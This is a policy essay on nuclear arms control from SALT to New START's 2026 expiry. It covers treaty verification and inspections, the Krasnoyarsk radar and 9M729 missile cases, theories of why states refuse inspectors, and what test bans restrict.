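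The treaties of the 1970s explain the shape of this growth better than its size. SALT II never entered into force, but it would have allowed each side 820 silo missiles with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union stopped at 818. It is unlikely to have stopped so close to the limit by chance. But each of those missiles carried four to ten warheads, so the limit still allowed several thousand warheads.

Meanwhile, the part of the American arsenal that no treaty covered was shrinking. The total US stockpile, which includes short-range and stored weapons, peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to about 24,000 by 1980, according to figures the government later declassified. The armed forces had scrapped old air-defence and battlefield warheads they no longer wanted.

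### Cuts with and without a signature

By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations made the treaty possible, and the treaty eliminated weapons that neither side had planned to scrap alone. Many of the missiles were nearly new, so saving money cannot have been the main reason for destroying them. NATO had begun deploying its Pershing II missiles only in 1983, and the Soviet Union had fielded the SS-20 from 1976. The end of the Cold War is a better explanation, but the two governments signed the treaty in December 1987, almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell. The treaty required them to destroy missiles but not warheads, so each side could remove the nuclear components before destroying a missile and keep them.

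The effect of START I is harder to judge. Both forces fell by more than 40 percent between 1990 and 2001, and by the deadline both were far below the ceiling of 1,600 delivery vehicles, so that limit was probably not what held them down. But the United States had 5,949 warheads, just under the ceiling of 6,000, and that number barely changed over the next eight years, so it seems to have sized its warhead force to the treaty. The Russian total kept falling, to 3,897 in 2009, because Soviet missiles were wearing out and Moscow could not afford to replace them all.

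In one respect the treaty slowed the cuts. From 1997 to 2001 the US Congress barred the president from going below START I levels before START II took effect. Probably the most valuable effect of START I, which the table's totals do not show, was to help remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. About 3,300 strategic warheads were in these countries when the Soviet Union broke up. A 1992 protocol made all three parties to the treaty and committed them to give up nuclear weapons, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. American money and Russian pressure helped, but the treaty gave all the governments a framework for the transfer.

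The cuts in short-range weapons did not require a treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. START I, by contrast, had taken nine years to negotiate. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992, and much of the drop came from these withdrawals.

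The end of the Cold War explains nearly everything here. Artillery shells based in West Germany could reach no farther than East Germany, and the two countries had just reunited. Washington also feared that Soviet commanders might lose control of thousands of small, portable weapons. Bush wanted Gorbachev to act quickly, before the Soviet Union broke up.

Because the pledges were informal, neither side ever had a right to check what the other had done. American officials later accused Russia of not fulfilling some of the pledges. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that Russia has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, and in their survey of American forces they count about 100 tactical bombs in Europe. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, called the imbalance an "intolerable disadvantage"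 in February 2026. The unwritten restraint has nevertheless lasted. US estimates of the Russian total fell from 2,000–4,000 some fifteen years ago to 1,000–2,000 recently, and a large increase that the Pentagon predicted in 2020 has not happened.

The United States made another big cut on its own between 2001 and 2008, reducing its stockpile from about 10,500 warheads to about 5,300. SORT, the only new treaty of the period, limited deployed strategic warheads but did not limit the total stockpile. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* attributes the long decline both to new planning requirements after the Cold War and to compliance with treaties. The dates suggest that the new requirements did more to reduce the total stockpile.

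New START set three limits on each side: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The third was meant to stop either country from keeping spare launchers and loading them quickly. The United States had 1,124 launchers and bombers in 2011 and had to cut 324 of them. It converted 30 B-52 bombers to conventional weapons and disabled four tubes on each missile submarine, and Kristensen (2017) reported in *New START Data* that it had reached all three limits. Russia was already under the limits on deployed warheads and on deployed missiles and bombers when the treaty took effect, so those two limits required no cuts from it, and it had slightly more of both in 2022 than in 2011.

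Even the American cuts were easy to reverse. A sceptical commentary from 2010, the New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, disputed news reports that the treaty would reduce arsenals "by a third", since the United States then had 846 missiles and bombers and the new limit was 700. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes that the treaty's rules for converting or eliminating weapons were far less demanding than those of START I. The treaty also did not limit warheads removed from their missiles, and the United States still stores about 1,930.

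Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan have never accepted treaty limits on the size of their arsenals. Britain and France each cut theirs by about half after the Cold War. China kept to a few hundred warheads for decades while the United States and the Soviet Union had ten thousand each, then began its build-up while New START was in force. India and Pakistan have steadily expanded theirs. Since no treaty limits were involved, relations with rivals explain these cases. The United States and Russia would therefore probably have cut deeply in the 1990s without START I, though perhaps less evenly, and with each side guessing at what the other had kept.

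### What followed when earlier treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. Putin had warned two years earlier that Russia would respond by abandoning the whole system of arms treaties, and many American critics predicted an arms race. Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. Russia did renounce START II, which had not taken effect, but it signed SORT with the United States in May 2002. Its strategic force kept shrinking for most of the decade, so in 2009 the critics would have seemed wrong.

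Renouncing START II left Russia free to keep building land-based missiles with MIRVs. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons as the answer to American missile defences. They included Sarmat, a heavy silo missile; Avangard, a gliding warhead that manoeuvres on its way down; and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that Russia tested Burevestnik in October 2025 over a claimed 14,000 kilometres. Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule, and made its first known successful flight in four years on 12 May 2026.

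It is unclear how much of this resulted from the end of the ABM Treaty. Sarmat replaces a Soviet missile that Russia would have had to replace anyway. Kristensen and colleagues attribute Russia's modernization partly to a long-held fear of American defences, but also to a wish for parity and prestige and to weak conventional forces. A cruise missile that can fly for fifteen hours by an unexpected route is harder to explain without missile defence. The United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, too few to stop a Russian attack, so Moscow was reacting to what Washington might build later.

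Banned weapons appeared before the INF Treaty collapsed. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing the 9M729, a banned cruise missile, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Opponents of withdrawal predicted a missile race in Europe and Asia. Sixteen days after withdrawing, the United States tested a ground-launched missile of the banned range, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia has since fired the 9M729 at Ukraine. It has also used the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry several warheads, and deployed it to Belarus. Within about five years of the treaty's end, both sides had therefore fielded weapons of the kind it banned. All the ones Russia has fired carried conventional warheads, and a government fighting a large war might have openly broken the ban even if the treaty had survived.

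Russia's arsenal did not visibly grow after it suspended New START in February 2023. The US State Department assessed with high confidence that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, though it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. US officials could no longer be more precise because inspections and data exchanges had stopped.

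### After February 2026

Putin proposed on 22 September 2025 that both countries keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but according to Liang, the Russian foreign ministry confirmed on the eve of expiry that Washington had not formally replied. In a post on 5 February 2026, Trump called instead for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty". *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Cyprus Mail, reported the post as a rejection, and an American official, Christopher Yeaw, later described the offer as rejected. Axios also reported talks in Abu Dhabi about a six-month informal understanding, but no public agreement followed. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States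 did.

Experts disagreed about what would happen after New START expired. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) warned that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons in weeks and might double their deployed forces within a few years. Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026) collected opinions just before the expiry. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, said Russia could "sprint away from us" in adding warheads because it had kept fielding missiles with MIRVs. Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment expected Moscow to keep its strategic forces fairly level and compete in cheaper and less regulated areas. Pavel Podvig, who has tracked Russian nuclear forces for decades, doubted that Russia would worry much about whether the United States had 1,550 warheads or 3,550.

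Both countries can upload, and the Federation of American Scientists and Kristensen and colleagues have estimated by how much.

| Weapons | Extra US warheads | Extra Russian warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 | years |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 | many months |
| Bombers | up to 800 weapons available | hundreds | days or weeks |

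The realistic estimate for submarines is lower than the maximum because planners dislike filling every missile. If each missile carries eight warheads, a submarine cannot fire a small salvo, so the force would lose the limited options that Colby and others want. Keeping bombers loaded would expose their weapons to accidents and theft.

So far there is more evidence of preparations to deploy additional warheads than of an actual increase. The Nautilus Institute's *After New START* describes a December 2024 law that allows the US Air Force to make its 30 converted B-52s nuclear-capable again, and The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes the service as ready to do so if ordered. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) relays a report that a Minuteman missile tested on 3 March carried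 two warheads. That is weak evidence of a decision to deploy more, because the air force also tested a Minuteman with several warheads in 2024, while the treaty was in force. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, complained in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to load more warheads, but acknowledged that it had announced no increase.

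Talks have not resumed either. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (20 October 2026) reports that Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov did not yet see the conditions for a dialogue with Washington on strategic stability.

### China's build-up and a shared cap of 700

In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a warhead stockpile in the low 200s. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it grew from about 600 to 620 during 2025. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, July 2026) still gives a figure of about 600, with more warheads in production. American officials expect China to have over 1,000 by 2030. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but many are empty silos.

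American opponents of New START gave this growth as their main reason for letting the treaty expire. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) argues that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty, so extending it would have bound only the United States, at a time when it might soon face two nuclear peers. China answers that its arsenal is far too small for it to join reduction talks. Each position makes sense for the government that holds it, and together they rule out a treaty on warhead numbers for now.

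On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their countries had made the same statement with Britain and France in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began issuing nuclear warnings. The only new element was a promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, for which they gave no time frame, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

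Two days later, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis proposed a subject for it. Under the proposal in *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026), each of the three presidents would state that his country will keep no more than 700 deployed strategic delivery vehicles as long as the other two do the same. New START had the same limit, and all three countries are below it.

| Deployed vehicles | US, 2022 | Russia, 2022 | China, 2025 | China with all launchers loaded |
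|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 396 | 310 | 400 | 550 |
| Submarine missiles | 220 | about 160 | up to 72 | up to 72 |
| Bombers | 43 | up to 70 | about 20 | about 20 |
| All three kinds | 659 | 540 | about 492 | about 642 |

The pledge is attractive because the three countries are much closer in delivery vehicles than in warheads. None of them would have to dismantle anything, and satellites can count missiles and bombers without inspectors. Lewis sees the pledge as a way to buy time, since Chinese growth is likely to push Washington to load more warheads onto its existing delivery vehicles and then to add more vehicles, which would push Moscow to respond. Governments find it hard to stop such increases once they have planned and paid for them.

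Lewis accepts that the cap, like the launcher ceiling of 1972, would not limit warheads. The United States could add 800 or 900 warheads to its missiles while staying at 659 vehicles, and China could load every launcher it has and then replace single-warhead missiles with missiles that carry several. If the pledge diverted money from extra missiles into extra warheads per missile, it would make silos more tempting targets. But all three governments can already do that, so the pledge would restrict one kind of growth without permitting any new kind. It would also be difficult to break in secret, because a new missile field is hard to hide.

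### Two readings of the lapses

This record could mean that deterrence does not need treaties. Deployed strategic forces shrank after the ABM Treaty ended. New START lost its inspections and then its legal force, but the predicted rush to upload warheads has not happened. Waltz would have expected this, and Podvig's remark about 3,550 American warheads suggests that some Russians share Waltz's view.

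The other reading is that the harm from losing a treaty comes late. The ABM Treaty ended sixteen years before Putin presented the weapons that he said were a response. Loading more warheads onto submarines takes many months, and loading them onto silo missiles takes years, so the first ten months were likely to be quiet whatever the two governments had decided. Both had also planned their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that New START's limits would hold, and their programmes are late and over budget. The new American silo missile, Sentinel, is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 percent over its original cost. Production delays may currently be limiting the arsenals as much as the governments' caution is.

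The idea that the harm comes late can become impossible to disprove unless it is tied to dates, since any quiet period can count as a delay. Russia will reconsider its voluntary limits in 2027, the United States could load its reserve warheads onto submarines within a year or two of an order, and replacement missiles will enter service in the 2030s in whatever numbers governments choose before then. If the two countries still deploy about 1,550 warheads each by the mid-2030s, with no new agreement, the first reading will look much stronger. Outsiders may have trouble telling, however. Kristensen and colleagues expect their estimates of Russian forces to become less reliable without treaty data, so a small increase could already have happened unnoticed.

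The ABM Treaty case moderately supports the view that the harm from ending a treaty comes late. After the INF Treaty ended, weapons it had banned returned within a few years. Neither case shows that ending the treaty made nuclear war more likely.

### Fewer weapons and lower risk

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at roughly 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,187, according to Kristensen and Korda. The risk of nuclear war has not necessarily fallen by a similar proportion, because a warhead count does not measure risk. The Soviet Union had only about 3,000 warheads during the Cuban crisis of 1962, and the 1986 peak came when relations were improving. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. The number available for use rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026.

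The chance of nuclear use depends less on how many warheads governments have than on how they deploy them, what they are prepared to use them for, and how bitter their disputes are. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. In 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, from a conventional attack that threatens the state's existence to one that poses a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territory. Its deployed force hardly changed. Gebara (2026), in testimony to Congress for the US Air Force, described China as shifting towards launching on warning of an attack and as having probably loaded more than 100 silos. One country preparing to launch faster may add more danger than several hundred extra warheads in storage.

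Cuts reduce the harm a war would cause if they go deep enough. If a full exchange would involve 3,000 warheads and a treaty halves that number, far fewer people might die from blast and fire, although 1,500 warheads would still destroy both countries. The expected loss falls even if the yearly chance of war stays the same. An analyst who counts warheads can demonstrate this benefit much more easily than a fall in the chance of war.

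Some cuts probably also lower the chance of nuclear use. The withdrawals of 1991 removed thousands of small weapons from ships and front-line units, where an officer might have lost one or fired one in the confusion of battle. The United States later chose to reduce its silo missiles to one warhead each, which made each silo a less rewarding target. New START let each side decide its own mix of weapons. A count of the whole arsenal would not show these benefits, which came from where the weapons were and how many warheads each missile carried.

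## What verification caught and missed

The United States knew that Russia had 1,549 deployed strategic warheads in September 2022 because Russia had declared the number and American inspectors had spent nine years checking such declarations. Satellites could not have counted the warheads. How much safety a limit provides depends partly on whether the other side can detect a breach and how it responds.

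### How a limit is checked

Satellites and other national technical means supply most of the information used to verify arms control treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Satellites can find silos, submarines in port and bombers on runways, but clouds block their view and they cannot distinguish a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one. Test bans rely on seismometers, which detect underground explosions. Since the 1980s, treaties have added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections.

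Under New START, each side declared its total of deployed warheads twice a year, with separate figures for each missile and submarine base. The two sides notified each other of changes to keep the treaty database current. If one side took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, it had to tell the other within five days. Each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory, so that the other had time to point a satellite at the gate. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, a permanent number that inspectors could check against the database.

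By 1 February 2023 the two governments had exchanged 25,449 notifications, nearly six a day, and carried out 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The number of inspections had already reached 328 in 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Washington and Moscow suspended inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Until then they had carried out about 36 a year, the full allowance for both sides together. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of a new inspection, and Russia responded by exempting all its bases from inspection, saying that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. American officials replied that visas and air routes were available.

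### One inspection, from notice to count

New START allowed each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage depots. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the procedure for inspecting the bases.

The visiting side announced its arrival at least 32 hours ahead, without naming the base. Up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport, and within four hours their leader named the base in writing. Within another hour, the host had to ensure that no missile left the base, no silo door or submarine hatch opened, and nobody started work on warheads. If fewer than half of a land base's missiles were there, or fewer than 30 percent of a submarine base's, the team could pick another base or go home without using up a visit. Otherwise the host had 24 hours to get the team to the base.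 Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota had 24 hours' warning before ten Russians examined its Minuteman missiles in August 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*.

An escort at the base gave the inspectors the number of warheads on each deployed missile before the team leader chose one missile to check. The host therefore had to commit to every figure without knowing which one the inspectors would test.

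At a silo, the inspectors confirmed its position with a satellite receiver and watched from no more than 50 metres away as the crew opened the door and removed the front section, which holds the warheads. The crew could prepare the section out of sight and cover each warhead to hide its design. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from within five metres. If the host declared that an object was not nuclear, the host could prove this with a neutron detector, whose reading had to stay below a threshold calculated from background radiation. The team then checked the vehicle or room for warheads the crew might have removed and hidden.

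The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts this as a major improvement on START I, whose inspectors could confirm only that a missile carried no more than the number of warheads assigned to its type. Ten missiles a year is still a small sample of the roughly 470 Russia had deployed in 2022. The table assumes that inspectors choose missiles at random, spend all ten visits on them, and look for missiles that secretly carry two extra warheads each.

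| Share of missiles overloaded | Extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | about 50 | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | about 95 | 65% | 99.5% |
| 20% | about 190 | 89% | over 99.9% |

Verification would probably have detected a militarily significant violation within a year or two. It might never have detected a violation of ten warheads, but so few would hardly have mattered against a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because inspectors could not choose to inspect a missile on a submarine at sea.

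Even with inspections, Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the submarine tubes and B-52 bombers the United States had converted were unable to carry nuclear weapons. The United States had shown Russia the converted items and offered further visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Congress has since paid to reopen the tubes, which suggests that Russia had reason to ask how permanent the conversion was.

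### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. A large radar in the interior can guide interceptors as well as give warning. It also takes years to build, so its construction would be an early sign of a nationwide defence, which the treaty banned.

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed such a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, close to Soviet missile bases and almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern border it faced. The station had been under construction for several years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay in detecting it to cloud and the long northern winter nights, although the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later compared the station's size to that of the pyramids.

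Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. A classified American report concluded that it could not track space launches and that it closed the last gap in Soviet coverage against incoming missiles, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. In a private December 1986 note, available from George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the antenna faced inland and that this contradicted the treaty.

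The Reagan administration accused Moscow publicly but took no military countermeasure. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the American arms control agency, said in 1985 that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. Washington did, however, refuse to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The Soviet Union stopped building it in October 1987, and in July 1988 offered to dismantle it if the United States kept to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Gorbachev dropped that condition in September 1989, and Shevardnadze admitted an "open violation" a month later. Demolition was under way by May 1990, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported.

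Almost seven years passed between the radar's discovery and its demolition, but it never went into operation. Satellites found it late, yet in time, because it was huge and slow to build. The Soviet Union may have chosen the site to save money, rather than as part of a secret missile defence. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets could have complied by building on the border at somewhat higher cost.

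### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty was harder to verify, because a cruise missile is small and its range is not visible from outside. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had got round the ban. The treaty allowed sea- and air-launched missiles to be tested at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and later fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile of a banned range that could be fired from a mobile launcher on land.

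American officials dated the first tests to 2008. They raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014, but did not name the missile until late 2017, after Russia had deployed it. In January 2019 Russia displayed the launcher and the missile's canister and gave the range as 480 kilometres, but observers could not verify the range by looking at the canister.

On-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, but they would probably have missed the 9M729 anyway. They covered declared sites and one Russian missile factory, at Votkinsk, and a different company developed the new missile. The United States found the missile by watching flight tests, but it would not reveal exactly what it had seen, so it could not easily convince doubters. Russia also accused the United States of violations, mainly that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire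 banned cruise missiles.

Washington tried two meetings of the treaty's compliance commission, sanctions on the manufacturer and research into a ground-launched missile before it withdrew in 2019. For about eleven years after the first test, only the United States was fully complying with the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That description fits the 9M729 case better than Krasnoyarsk, where the United States could withhold a new treaty that Gorbachev wanted. By 2014 Russia did not want a new treaty badly enough to give up the missile. The United States detected both violations, though slowly, and the outcome in each case depended on what the violator stood to lose.

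### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even when limits would save both of them money and inspections could expose cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because an inspector who learns enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to attack.

In their model, one state might secretly build weapons and another monitors it. Leaving out a discount for the future, the first state keeps its promise if

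(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the value of the deal the cheater would lose, G is the gain from having the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose that S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 0.1. Before counting the possible loss of the deal, cheating is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, and the state will comply only if τ is at least 0.44.

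If satellites and spies alone push τ above 0.4, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If they provide only 0.3, a deal requires the first state to open its bases. But if any inspection good enough to push τ above 0.4 also reveals where that state hides its mobile missiles, the monitoring state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. No level of inspection is then both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, so they go on arming. In the model, if inspection revealed only compliance, the states could always make a deal possible by adding inspectors, however tempting it was to cheat.

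Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms competitions that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction occurred at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the sites of the security office that both hid weapons work and guarded him. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams while it was supporting coup plotters. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials worried that inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

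Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, because checking those limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military stores it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

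Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War talks with later successes. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972 after satellites had improved. In talks on medium-range missiles, American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere" until officials realised that this would give Soviet inspectors free access to American factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections instead. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

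The Iraqi evidence is the strongest, because the recordings show what the leaders feared. The Cold War comparisons are weaker, since much else changed between failure and success. A freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a position far behind the United States, but by 1972 it led in launchers. Gorbachev, who accepted the INF inspections, wanted better relations with the West in a way that earlier Soviet leaders had not. Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that debate focuses on how to prove compliance without inviting espionage, and examines why adversaries do or do not negotiate at all.

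### New START and China as tests

New START inspections seem designed to verify warhead counts without helping either side plan an attack. Inspectors saw covered shapes for 15 minutes, could not use their own cameras, and spoke only to escorts. They learned how many warheads one missile carried but little about how to destroy it, since both sides already knew where the silos were, and the inspections did not reveal the positions of submarines at sea.

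Russia's later refusal of inspections fits the theory only in part. By February 2023, when Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base. In the speech announcing the suspension, Putin said that the West was helping with such attacks and that it was absurd for Americans to expect to inspect Russian bases. The war had made inspections more dangerous, as the theory would predict. But Russia had closed its bases to inspectors four months before the first of those strikes, which came in December 2022. It also stopped attending the treaty's consultative commission, where it had no secrets to expose, citing Washington's "extremely negative" policy. Those steps look more like political retaliation over the war.

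China is the harder case. Its government controls the press, and the military runs the sites that inspectors would visit. Its arsenal was also small until recently, so it relied more than the superpowers did on hiding the number and location of its missiles. If a rival learned where 50 missiles were, Russia would still have hundreds left, but China might lose most of its ability to retaliate. Coe and Vaynman expect a state in this position to refuse inspections. China does admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also fits their argument because those inspectors mostly visit sites with fewer nuclear secrets.

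China has refused talks as well as inspections, however. It declined to join arms talks in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), and reportedly rejected an American offer of talks without preconditions in 2023. Fear of inspectors cannot explain these refusals, but China's stated reason, that its arsenal is too small to limit, can. The proposed pledge to keep no more than 700 delivery vehicles would be a clearer test, because satellites could check most of it. In 2021, researchers found China's new silo fields, still under construction, in commercial satellite images. If Beijing turned down a limit that needs no inspectors, the main obstacle would be its wish to keep building.

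### What intelligence stopped after 2023

Russia ended its notifications and data updates on 28 February 2023. The United States withheld its data the next month and its notifications from June, though it published its totals in May. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists what the United States lost: the total number of Russian warheads and how many were at each base, the number on each missile, the right to check up to ten missiles a year, and notice when missiles went into storage or submarines into long repairs. The two sides also stopped exchanging flight-test data. Satellites could not replace this information. The department added that full cooperation would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number of Russian warheads.

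The loss is most serious for small changes, such as a crew adding warheads to a missile inside a silo or a closed building. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, point out that Russia would not know if American submarines went out with more warheads. The treaty's definitions have also lapsed, so a promise to keep to its limits no longer has an agreed meaning. Lewis considers Russia's Oreshnik missile in Belarus a breach of New START, but Russia classes it as an intermediate-range weapon, which the treaty did not cover.

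Congress also lost information when New START ended, because the executive branch no longer has to certify to the Senate each year that American satellites are good enough to monitor Russian compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to restore such requirements by law.

### Does information help without limits?

New START's limits on deployed warheads and delivery vehicles required no cuts from Russia, so for those weapons the treaty's main benefit to Washington may have been information. Nelson (2018) argues in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* that governments increasingly value agreements for the information they provide, and that officials who lack it assume the worst.

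Suppose, as an invented example, that Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads and adds none. With inspections, American analysts might put the total between 1,500 and 1,600. After some years without them, they might say between 1,300 and 2,100. A commander who has to plan for the top of that range would want forces to match 550 warheads that do not exist. If Russian planners reason the same way, both countries build, and each then has real evidence that the other is building. Michael Elliott, who represented the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, expects something like this. He told Dumbacher (2026), in *Nukes Without Limits*, that estimates would widen and commanders would "probably ask for more stuff".

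The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. In the late 1950s American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961. That year analysts used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The discovery, made without a treaty, ended the panic over a "missile gap". Yet the Kennedy administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a programme that also had support for other reasons. Inspections lapsed between December 2009, when START I expired, and early 2011, and neither country visibly built up its forces, although both governments expected a new treaty soon.

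The present gap has lasted longer, and American planners want more warheads. But they usually cite the growth of China's arsenal, which satellites can observe, so nobody can yet tell how much of the demand comes from uncertainty about Russia. Information can also cause alarm. For example, if inspectors had found 1,900 Russian warheads where Washington expected 1,550, American forces would probably have grown faster.

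Some experts recommend that governments exchange data without a treaty and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service. New START contained such a promise, which expired with the treaty. Information from satellites may bear most directly on the risk of nuclear use. Uncertainty about warhead totals has slower effects, through budgets and weapons production. If a warning satellite goes blind, Dumbacher notes, analysts may suspect that an attack has begun, and they would have minutes to decide whether the cause was a fault, a test or a war.

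## What test bans stopped

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country where it happens, so other governments can check most of a test ban without visiting anyone's bases. Test bans restrict what weapons designers can learn. Unlike New START, they don't limit the size of arsenals, so any effect they have on the risk of nuclear use has to come from restricting what designers learn.

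### What designers learn from an explosion

The simplest nuclear bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. American scientists were so confident in this design that they didn't test it before the attack on Hiroshima, and South Africa later built six such bombs without testing any. Plutonium bombs are harder to build because conventional explosives must squeeze the core evenly from all sides. The United States tested one in New Mexico in July 1945 before using the design on Nagasaki.

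A test ban cannot stop a country from building a crude first bomb, but it makes a powerful warhead small enough for a missile much harder to develop. Designers usually boost such a warhead by putting a little fusion fuel in its core, where neutrons from the fusion speed up the splitting of the plutonium. Most modern warheads also have a second stage, which the first compresses and ignites. Without tests, a country new to nuclear weapons has to rely on calculations that nobody has checked against an explosion. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and its sixth, in 2017, yielded well over a hundred.

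*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, gives further reasons for experienced nuclear powers to test. Designers want to be sure that a crash or fire that sets off the conventional explosive at one point will not cause a nuclear explosion. They also use tests to expose satellites and missile parts to the radiation of a real blast, try out new designs and check their computer models. The United States carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China carried out 45 with poorer instruments, so a ban that every country obeys preserves a large American and Russian lead in knowledge.

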